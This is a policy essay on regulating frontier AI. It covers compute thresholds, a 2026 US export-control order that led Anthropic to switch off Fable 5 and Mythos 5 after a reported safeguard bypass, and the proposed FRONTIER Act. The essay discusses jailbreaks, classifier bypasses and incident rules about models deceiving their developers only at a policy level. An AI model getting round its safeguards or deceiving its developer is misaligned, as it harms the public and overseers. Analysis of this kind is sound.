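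Their main complaint about compute thresholds is that training is only one source of a model's abilities. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which could "think" before answering and did better with more time. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly used too little training compute to fall under SB 1047.

Training compute is also hard to define. Legislators would have to decide whether to count the compute used to generate training data with other models, and the compute used in training runs that fail and restart from an earlier point. If a covered model helped invent a way to train its successor with much less compute, the law might not cover the successor. States could answer these questions differently, and developers would have a reason to stay just below the threshold.

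Some dangers also come from how a company handles its models and secrets, whether or not it releases anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention protecting new algorithms from theft and watching for insiders who might sabotage safety systems. Regulating the company would cover these activities. The three state laws go partway by using a revenue test and requiring frameworks to address internal use, but they still apply only to developers that cross the computing threshold.

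The argument about coverage is persuasive for the largest developers. A spending test would also cover a well-funded laboratory with no product and so no revenue. But it would not cover a small firm that cheaply modified a powerful model to remove its safeguards. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might someday pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

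A company-level rule could also solve part of the baseline problem, in which every release complies but the total risk climbs. A developer with a single yearly risk allowance would have to fit all its releases and internal use within it. Someone would still have to choose the allowance. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the requirements should be, so regulating companies is compatible with either letting them choose the limit or having someone else choose it.

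### Whether developers should keep the choice for now

Ball and Ramakrishnan think that reducing uncertainty about the risks is arguably the main task of regulation at this stage. This is the best reason for letting developers choose the limit. Developers know most about their own models, and a limit that legislators set today could easily be wrong. It might restrict a capability that turns out to be harmless or miss a danger that nobody has thought of. Competing frameworks let officials see which methods work before they require any. American nuclear regulators also worked for decades without a numerical goal.

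This argument depends on the laws producing knowledge, but their rules on reporting incidents are weak. Three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If a model broke into another company's computers without deceiving its developer or injuring anyone, and the damage stayed below $1 billion, the developer would probably not have to report it. The first version of New York's law would have covered any theft of model weights or serious failure of controls that clearly showed an increased risk. Without reports of such near misses, AI regulators will lack the failure records that made numerical goals possible for reactors.

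The objection to leaving the choice with developers is that a company can lose no more than it owns in a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worth $100 billion expects to earn $1 billion from releasing a model, and that a catastrophe would cost the world $1 trillion. If the company considers only its own money, it gains from release as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. If users would gain another $2 billion, the total benefit is $3 billion, and release is worthwhile for society as a whole only if the chance is below 0.3%, so the company would accept more than three times as much risk as the public should.

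With different numbers, the company could be too cautious. If users gained $20 billion, release would be worthwhile up to a 2.1% chance of catastrophe, but the company would still stop at 1%. Executives also care about more than money, and some probably worry about catastrophe more than legislators do. But nothing in the arrangement ensures that the company's limit matches the one the public would choose.

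The case for learning first is therefore a reason to postpone a binding numerical limit, but it gives little support for letting the developer choose that limit later. Legislators have already defined the event they want to prevent. In the meantime, they could require each large developer to publish, in addition to a description of its thresholds, the yearly likelihood of that event it would accept and its own estimate of the current likelihood. The estimates would be rough, and some developers would give very wide ranges, but voters could compare one company's risk tolerance with another's and with their own.

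## The US order that withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

California, New York and Illinois do not let officials withdraw a frontier model for being too dangerous, and Congress had given no federal agency that power either. In June 2026 the federal government got much the same result with export controls, the rules on which goods and technologies may go to foreigners. After one letter from the Commerce Secretary, Anthropic switched off its two newest models worldwide. No law set how much risk such a model may pose, so the company and the government decided that between themselves.

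### The review that the White House considered in May

In April 2026 Anthropic gave an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to about 50 partners through Project Glasswing. It kept the group small because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

By early May the White House was weighing an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models before release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that a working group of executives and officials would have designed the process. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to block them. Under their plan, public-sector experts would have gathered evidence, and developers would still have decided whether to release the models.

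President Trump was due to sign a draft executive order on 21 May. He rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, under which participation is voluntary. Developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use. Agencies had until August to set up a formal process for assessing models' cyberattack capabilities. The President therefore decided against compulsory review only ten days before his Commerce Secretary acted.

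### From release to restoration

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders |
| 12 June | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requires a licence before any foreign national may use either model, and Anthropic disables both for everyone |
| 26 June | Lutnick allows approved organisations to use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Lutnick removes the licence requirement for both models |
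| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful help with hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to defenders it trusted.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Its restrictions covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic employees in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) puts the deadline for compliance at 90 minutes. Anthropic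 had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so Americans lost access to the models too.

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is a regulation about items that could reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

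Both were legally doubtful. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology, and it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress would extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a firm with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the department's authority. A judge might have required the clear authority that the Supreme Court demanded in *West Virginia v. EPA*, though courts often give the executive more room on national security.

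Over the next two weeks Anthropic worked with officials and trained a new classifier. Anthropic says it stops the reported method of bypassing the safeguards more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. On 26 June Lutnick allowed organisations on an approved list to use Mythos 5 and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. The model with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because the government could choose who used it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to change the list "at any time".

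Four days later he lifted the controls entirely. He wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

### How dangerous the bypass was

The episode began when the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The administration says Anthropic did not take the problem seriously, and a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government had based the order on its own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

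Officials did not explain their reasoning at the time, but it is easy to make a respectable case for the order. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. In Fable 5, only the safeguards keep that ability from the public. A small gap in them may indicate larger ones, and Anthropic had said that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Even Mayer Brown, which calls the legal theory novel, accepts that the public record gave the finding of unacceptable risk a factual basis.

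Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day as the order, the company complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. Its later tests found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same results. The company also argued that nobody can yet make a model impossible to bypass, so recalling models over findings like this one would stop every developer from releasing new ones.

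That argument is strong against a rule that allows no bypasses. Such a rule would be another limit of zero, like the Delaney clause, and every current model would probably fail it. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in December 2025 that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The comparison with weaker models is less decisive because it depends on the baseline. This bypass added almost nothing to what attackers could already do with the models on sale, but tests of it would not have given much reassurance to an official worried about what the next bypass might unlock. Anthropic could have been right about the reported flaw while the government was right to be nervous about the model. To settle the dispute on its merits, someone would have had to decide beforehand how serious a bypass must be before a model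 is withdrawn, and whether the government or the developer has to prove its case.

Anthropic has since begun to draft part of such a rule with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposes to score each bypass by how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily people could discover it. Companies and officials would use the same method to estimate severity, and developers would use the score to decide how quickly to respond. The method would not by itself set the score at which a government may withdraw a model, and the companies that sell the models are poorly placed to choose that score on the public's behalf.

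### What the testing institutes had examined

Two public institutes have the expertise to test models like these: the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British government's UK AISI. Anthropic wrote in its 12 June statement that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak.

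Neither institute had the power to approve or forbid the release. Their testing depends on agreements with developers, and Anthropic chose to launch. Three days later a cabinet member with no technical role restricted the model. On its face, his order also barred UK AISI's staff, as foreign nationals, from a model whose safeguards they had helped to test.

Kessler told the House committee that CAISI, not his bureau, is responsible for assessing models. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers have tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If so, the Commerce Department's own specialists thought well of safeguards that the department had considered too weak. Two things could innocently explain the difference. CAISI may have formed its view only during the talks, and safeguards can be the best in the industry and still be inadequate for a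 model this capable.

But nobody outside the government could tell whether Lutnick had followed his experts, overruled them or acted before they had finished. In the aducanumab case, outsiders could at least see that the advisers had voted against the drug. Publishing a summary of CAISI's findings, with the sensitive details removed, would have let outsiders compare Lutnick's decision with what his experts had found.

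### Terms settled in private

The June episode was a case of bargaining because Anthropic could not look up what it had to do to get its models back. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask which criteria he would use to lift the restriction, who would decide, and whether anyone had tested other companies' models against the same standard (Representative Liccardo's office, 2026). If Lutnick had given the criteria, Anthropic's engineers would have known what to build. Duncan (2026) reported on the day of the letter that the government had offered no official explanation.

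The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but Kessler said that an is-informed letter does not need their sign-off and that this one had not gone through interagency review.

The terms of the settlement are also hard to reconstruct. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate. On 30 June Anthropic published a list of commitments. It said it would give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, notify them of serious bypasses, share threat intelligence before publishing it, set up joint research teams, and provide significant computing power for government testing and research.

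Most of these promises would probably make the public safer, and some continued work that Anthropic was already doing. But providing computing power for government research does not repair Fable 5's safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell which promises officials demanded as a condition, which Anthropic volunteered to improve relations, and which it would have made anyway. They also cannot tell whether a company with less to offer would have waited longer.

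The department had a more public option. Mayer Brown points out that the department could list a technology in a holding category for items it has not yet classified. If it had listed the technical characteristics that worried it, the restriction would have applied to any developer whose model had them, and developers could have checked their own models.

### GPT-5.6 and the chip licences

The government treated OpenAI more gently that month, but no more transparently. On 26 June OpenAI limited its newest model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. Mayer Brown, without naming the company, reports that the developer did this at the government's request after showing officials what the model could do. OpenAI described the arrangement as a short-term step towards wider release in the following weeks. According to Axios, it also called the government's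 reviews unsustainable.

OpenAI could in theory have refused, since the June executive order made cooperation voluntary. But the request came within two weeks of Anthropic losing both its models. Kessler later linked the two events when a congressman asked him how the government could get the next developer to come forward. He answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that believes him has to treat the voluntary review as a licensing requirement, without the published criteria or right of appeal that a licensing law would normally provide.

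The US government had already negotiated with chip makers over export controls. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15% of their revenue from selling certain AI chips to China, in return for export licences. Chinese buyers would receive the same chips with or without the payment, so it did not reduce any danger the chips posed to national security. If the chips posed no danger, the government had little reason to withhold the licences.

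No evidence has emerged that Anthropic paid for the return of its models, and improving a classifier at least addresses the risk that officials cited. The chip deal is still relevant because the same department used the same kind of power. The chip makers' payment was public, but a developer that saw a security restriction lifted in exchange for revenue may reasonably wonder what else the department would accept.

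### The Pentagon dispute

Singling out Anthropic was also awkward because the company had already clashed with the Trump administration. During contract talks with the Defense Department in early 2026, it asked that the military not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and that military contractors could no longer do business with it.

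The Congressional Research Service reports that Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one designation and Hegseth's instruction to contractors, and held that the department had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights to free speech and due process. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld a second designation, made under another statute, so the department may keep Anthropic's products out of its own systems.

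The dispute gave observers a reason to doubt that the June order was neutral. HSF Kramer discusses the dispute and the order together, and adds that shortly before Fable 5's release, Anthropic's chief executive had published an open letter asking for more regulation to block unsafe models. The suspicion remains unproven. A different department issued the June order, a technical report prompted it, and officials also restrained OpenAI, which had made a deal with the Pentagon. Officials lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks, which would be odd if they had meant to punish the company.

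Still, a government that has recently tried to drive a company out of an entire market will struggle to persuade people that its next action against that company is purely technical. A published standard would have helped officials as much as Anthropic, because officials could have used it to show that any developer with the same test results would have received the same letter.

### Whether officials need this freedom

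The best argument for leaving such decisions to political officials is that they can act quickly. Writing a regulation usually takes months, and attackers may need only days. Suppose, with invented numbers, that switching off a harmless model for three days does 3 units of harm to its users, while leaving a seriously flawed one running for that long does 300 units of harm to the public. By the rule used earlier for releasing a model, a halt is worthwhile if the chance that the flaw is serious exceeds 3/(3 + 300), or about 1%. It may therefore be reasonable for officials to act on weak evidence.

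The same calculation also limits how long officials should wait before reconsidering a halt. If two days of testing lowered the estimated risk to 0.3%, the halt should end, because it would then cost more than it was expected to save. No published rule required Lutnick to review his order after three days or by any other deadline. The need for speed justifies a short emergency order, but it hardly justifies eighteen days of private talks. The proposed FRONTIER Act would write an emergency procedure into law.

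Officials may also have secret intelligence. If they knew that a foreign spy agency was trying to get around Fable 5's safeguards, publishing that could reveal how they found out. This is a good reason to withhold some evidence from the public, but a weaker reason to withhold it from Congress. In an August letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), five senators asked for an explanation and offered to receive part of it in a classified annex. The standard is also easier to publish than the evidence, because a government can announce what kind of bypass would justify a recall without revealing who has found one.

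The electoral accountability argument for letting Lutnick decide is that he serves an elected President, while nobody elected Anthropic's executives or CAISI's testers. The Supreme Court relied on similar reasoning about who should control executive power in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Lutnick signed the letter, so people who disliked the decision knew whom to blame. But voters cannot easily judge a decision without knowing the reason for it. When Kathleen Sebelius overruled the FDA on Plan B, she at least gave a reason that a judge could examine and reject.

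Despite these advantages, critics in both parties have warned of unequal treatment. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, other models that could do the same things stayed on sale throughout. The Republicans and Democrats who wrote the House letter asked what principled distinction the department was drawing. There may have been one, since none of those other models had Mythos 5's abilities behind its safeguards. But the department had not stated it, so rival developers could not tell whether it applied to them.

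Discretion also benefits people who can get an official's attention. An organisation on the approved list for Mythos 5 had an incentive to stay on good terms with Lutnick, who could remove it whenever he liked. A company might also gain from reporting a competitor's flaws to the White House. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also sells its own models, so its interests were mixed, though its researchers may just have reported what they found. When companies approach officials privately, the only way to tell an honest warning from a self-interested one is to trust the officials who received it.

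A private settlement also sets no precedent, whereas a court ruling or a regulator's published reasons for a refusal help show other companies where the limit lies. The senators feared that without such guidance developers would delay releases and customers would turn to Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the 12 June order, but this is weak evidence because many things can move a share price. The Congressional Research Service offers a better indication, citing reports that other countries renewed their efforts to depend less on American technology.

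Kessler was more hopeful, telling Congress that the restrictions were a step towards objective standards for reviewing frontier models across the government (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). He may be right, since American nuclear regulators also started without numerical goals. But they built up a public record of decisions that later regulators could study, while the June settlement left little for anyone outside the talks to learn from. Kessler also told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", so it is hard to guess how firm he expected the standards to be.

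### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

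The accord treats the signatories more equally than the June letters did, because they all publicly made the same promises. An external auditor could catch a company that neglects its own safety procedures, but the reported terms set no limit on risk for the auditor to apply. The Illinois law is similar in this respect, but it lets the state fine developers for violations, while nobody can fine a company for breaking the accord. The reported terms also bind only the companies, so they don't restrict when the Commerce Department may withdraw a model or require it to give reasons.

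On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Its head is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Counted from the announcement, the deadline is the beginning of February 2027.

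STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that the force answers to Trump and his chief of staff. Its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and a senior Pentagon technology official. The force will look at how companies report AI-related breaches and hacks, and how the government could respond better with its existing powers.

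Better incident reporting would be useful, since the state laws don't cover many near misses. The force could also prevent a repeat of June, when one department acted without formal review by the others. But as announced, it is a committee of political appointees that is due to write a report. It does not license models and is not independent of the President.

The force's instructions also leave the central value judgement open. Trump asked it to keep America in the lead and to protect the interests of all Americans, but did not say which comes first if a model that would extend the lead is also dangerous. Clayton hinted at his own view when he told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". He argued that being first would make the other risks easier to deal with. He may be right, but Tucker wants elected officials to make this kind of judgement about acceptable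 risk openly before they delegate the work.

If the force recommends published criteria that apply to every developer, its report could begin to replace negotiation with rules. But its remit is to work with existing powers, including the one Lutnick claimed in June, which suggests that negotiation will continue. Lifting the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did not withdraw that claim, so the government could still invoke it to restrict another model.

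## The FRONTIER Act: a legal standard, licensed verifiers and an emergency power

When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it had no published test for restricting a model and no deadline for reconsidering. On 23 July 2026, three weeks after Anthropic restored public access, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill that would supply both. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, would also set a federal legal test for how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. California, New York and Illinois chose not to include such a test in their own laws. Congress would write the test, private firms with a federal licence would apply it to the largest developers, and the Commerce Secretary would handle emergencies.

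The FRONTIER Act, which covers the most powerful models, began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that as many as eight House committees would have had to consider the draft, so the two split it into separate bills.

### Who would take each decision

The bill sorts developers into three tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must report serious incidents and publish a report with each new model. If, over the past three years, it has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, it must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does. If its revenue is above $5 billion and its spending above $10 billion, it must also hire an independent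 verification organization (IVO), a government-licensed private body that judges whether a developer's safeguards are adequate.

| Decision | Who would take it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| What to regulate | Congress | An Under Secretary of Commerce may raise the thresholds but not lower them |
| Tolerable level of risk | Congress in words, IVOs and the Under Secretary in practice | A model's benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk |
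| Burden of proof | Congress | Developers need no approval before release, and the government must justify an emergency order |
| Method of estimating risk | IVOs, with the Under Secretary's approval | Each IVO proposes its own tests when it applies for a licence |
| Verdict on one model | Developer | An IVO assesses the largest developers' safeguards but cannot block a release |
| Emergencies | Commerce Secretary | Orders expire unless the Secretary makes new findings |

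The spending tests partly follow the company-based regulation that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, but a developer also has to meet the revenue test. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion on its models and sold almost nothing would need neither a framework nor an IVO, though the Secretary could still issue an emergency order against it.

The thresholds can only rise, so if better methods let a company train a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, only Congress could bring that model under the law.

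Congress would define catastrophic risk much as the three states do, as the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A thousand separate attacks that each killed 40 people would fall outside the definition, despite killing 40,000 people in total.

### What the benefit test would permit

The IVO's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both.

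Suppose, with invented figures, that a model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year, and that the only catastrophe it could cause would kill 10,000 people. If an assessor values each life at $13 million, roughly the figure US agencies use, the catastrophe would cost $130 billion. The benefits outweigh the expected loss as long as the yearly probability of the catastrophe is below 20/130, or about 15%.

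At that limit, the model would cause about 1,540 expected deaths a year. Averaged over 340 million Americans, that is a yearly risk of about 4.5 in a million per person, roughly nine times the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal for prompt deaths near a reactor. It is still a small fraction of the risk of dying in a road crash, so an assessor who reported only the average could make the model sound fairly safe.

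But the average hides how the deaths would be spread over time. In most years the model would kill no one, and in about one year in six or seven it would kill 10,000 people at once. If the probability stayed the same, the chance of at least one such disaster within ten years would be about 81%. Few legislators who voted for the words "benefits outweigh" would think they had voted to allow that. The average also hides who gains and who loses, because the victims might all live in one city while the benefits went to the developer's customers and shareholders.

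The test has another weakness, which doesn't depend on large numbers. It compares total benefits with total risk, so a developer can pass without adding a precaution that would be worth its cost. The same model would pass even if it had a 10% yearly chance of causing the catastrophe, for an expected loss of $13 billion a year. A $100 million safeguard that halved the chance would save $6.5 billion a year in expected losses, but the developer could leave it out and still pass. A British nuclear operator would have to fit it, because the cost is nowhere near grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

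Much also depends on what counts as a benefit. If customers could get most of the same help from a rival's model, the new model might add only $1 billion in benefits. The bill doesn't specify whether an assessor should count the whole $20 billion or only the added $1 billion.

| Assumptions about the model | Highest yearly probability that passes |
|---|---|
| Benefits of $20 billion, 10,000 deaths | 15% |
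| The same, but counting only the $1 billion that rival models don't provide | 0.8% |
| Benefits of $20 billion, with a large disaster weighted at ten times its monetary cost | 1.5% |

The bill doesn't prescribe any of these calculations. An IVO could weight large disasters more heavily, as the Dutch nuclear limits do, or refuse to put a price on lives and rely on judgement. All these approaches seem to fit the definition, so two licensed IVOs could agree on every fact about a model and still permit risks that differ by a factor of ten or more. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments and could use them to choose one formula, but the bill doesn't require this.

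A test that counts benefits is still better than a limit of zero. It also requires someone to estimate risk and benefit together, while the state laws let developers describe their thresholds without saying what the public gets in return. But Congress would have decided only that benefits and risks should be weighed against each other. It would have left others to decide how much weight each gets, which is most of the value judgement.

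### After a bad assessment

An IVO would report at least every six months. It must send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to soften the findings before an official sees them. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. If the IVO later learns something that invalidates its findings, it must report again within seven days.

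A developer that fails to hire an IVO, withholds access or misses one of these steps can face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. But no clause plainly forbids a developer from releasing a model that fails the benefit test or from rejecting the IVO's recommendations. The Under Secretary might be able to fill this gap with a rule, since the licensing rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action". A developer would probably argue in court that such a large power needs clearer wording. Without such a rule, an IVO that found a developer's safeguards inadequate could only refer the case to the Commerce Secretary as an emergency or hope that publicity would change the developer's mind.

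Carpenter and Ezell argued that a regulator needs both the power to require tests and a veto. The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs good access to the evidence, including unredacted records and staff, but nobody would have a veto outside an emergency. The lack of a veto makes the bill easier to defend in court, because the Supreme Court has been more willing to accept private bodies that advise a public agency than private bodies that make binding decisions. But it also means the benefit test would have much less force than its place in the bill suggests.

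### Competing private regulators

The idea behind IVOs predates the bill. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments make AI companies buy regulatory services from licensed private regulators. The government would set the outcomes, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of achieving them. A regulator whose clients fell short would lose its licence. These firms could pay salaries that a government agency can't, and could change their tests without a year of rulemaking.

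California legislators have proposed parts of this. SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, and developers would seek it because it offered some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and give the public a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill has a legislature decide how much risk is tolerable. The FRONTIER Act goes further than SB 813 by stating a standard and making assessment compulsory for the largest developers.

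The theory works best where officials can observe the outcome. If a private regulator of self-driving cars was too lenient, its clients' cars would crash more often, and the government could revoke its licence within a year or two. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary must likewise revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation. But if an IVO approved a model with a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, there would be about a 90% chance of ten years without one. The IVO could collect fees for a decade before anyone had proof that its standards were too low.

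The developer also chooses and pays its assessor. Credit-rating agencies worked under the same arrangement before 2008, when they gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. The pressure to please clients may be worse for IVOs because they will have few possible customers. Probably fewer than ten American companies meet the top tier's tests, so an IVO might have two clients and lose half its income if one left. The bill forbids developers from tying the yearly compliance auditor's pay to the result, but it leaves the equivalent rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary.

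However, an IVO can keep its licence after a failure if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This gives an IVO a reason to report every weakness it finds. It may also lead to long lists of minor recommendations, which are easy to make and could make the important ones harder to notice. Nobody can know yet whether an IVO would worry more about losing its licence or losing its client.

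Lawsuits would add little pressure on IVOs to be careful. If a licensed IVO assessed a model that later contributed to a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. There is a reasonable case for some immunity, since a small firm could not pay for a $130 billion disaster and might otherwise refuse the work. But the bill would protect a careless IVO almost as well as a careful one. Congress could instead cap damages.

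The most basic objection is that a private firm would make a public value judgement. An IVO that decides whether to weight a disaster at one or ten times its monetary cost is deciding how much danger Americans should accept. Its staff don't answer to voters, and the law would exempt the reports it files with the government from freedom-of-information requests. People who thought an IVO too lenient would have to blame the Under Secretary who approved its methods, then the Secretary who appointed the Under Secretary, then the President, and each could plausibly say that someone else had made the judgement.

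This objection is strong against the bill as introduced, but Congress could answer much of it and still use private assessors. If the law or a published rule fixed the weights and the permitted probability, IVOs would mainly be estimating, and they would compete on how well they did it. Under the current bill, they could also compete by applying values that suit the client.

### The office behind the licences

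The bill depends on the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post it creates in a single line of its definitions. The Under Secretary would set the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, decide which modifications to a model count as substantial, license IVOs and revoke their licences, and receive incident reports. Rules for the first three tasks would be due within 180 days.

The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, although the Senate confirms the department's other under secretaries. The Constitution lets Congress give such appointments to the head of a department, so this is probably lawful, and the official could start work sooner than one who needed confirmation. But Senate approval is one of the few means of influence Congress has left since the Supreme Court ended most protection against dismissal. The Under Secretary could therefore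 be dismissed immediately for revoking a lenient IVO's licence.

The June draft would have given the regulator more resources. CAISI, which already tests models, would have licensed the IVOs, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts more than the usual government scale. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI, authorises no money, and allows fees only to cover the cost of registering developers. Congress can still fund the regulator through its yearly spending bills, and the sponsors may add to the text. Without money, though, the regulator would have to judge whether each IVO's tests were adequate with few staff who could run those tests.

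A shortage of assessors would also delay the law's effect. The largest developers would have to hire an IVO one year after the Under Secretary first licensed one that could take on a client. If Congress passed the bill on 1 July 2027 and the first such IVO were licensed a year later, no developer would need one until July 2029, two years after passage. Frontier models changed a great deal in the two years before the bill. The sponsors evidently foresaw some of this, because the bill would require the GAO to report every year on how many IVOs there were and how independent they were from the industry.

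### How the emergency power would work

Section 8 of the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but wouldn't need the Under Secretary's agreement.

The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If the danger is too imminent for that, the Secretary must say so in writing and offer the chance afterwards. Every order must describe the conduct that creates the risk, the criteria for lifting the order, and any corrective action that would remove the danger.

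| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Secretary sends the order and its basis to congressional committees | 3 days after the order |
| Developer asks for a hearing | 10 days after receiving the order |
| Secretary holds the hearing and decides | 30 days after the request |
| Provisional order lapses | 45 days at most |
| Final order lapses | 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
| Secretary answers a developer's application to lift an order | 14 days |

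At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that uses them. The Secretary must publish final orders, with redactions. The developer can challenge them in the federal district court in Washington, which can set aside an order that is arbitrary or unlawful. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

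This is far better than the procedure Lutnick used in June. The expiry dates matter most, because an official who must make a new finding every 90 days cannot leave a model switched off out of caution or neglect. As with the Treasury's reserve power over British interest rates, one person could act at once but would face a further check before extending the order. This check is weaker than Britain's because the Commerce Secretary, rather than the legislature, would conduct or delegate the hearing and then decide whether to renew the order.

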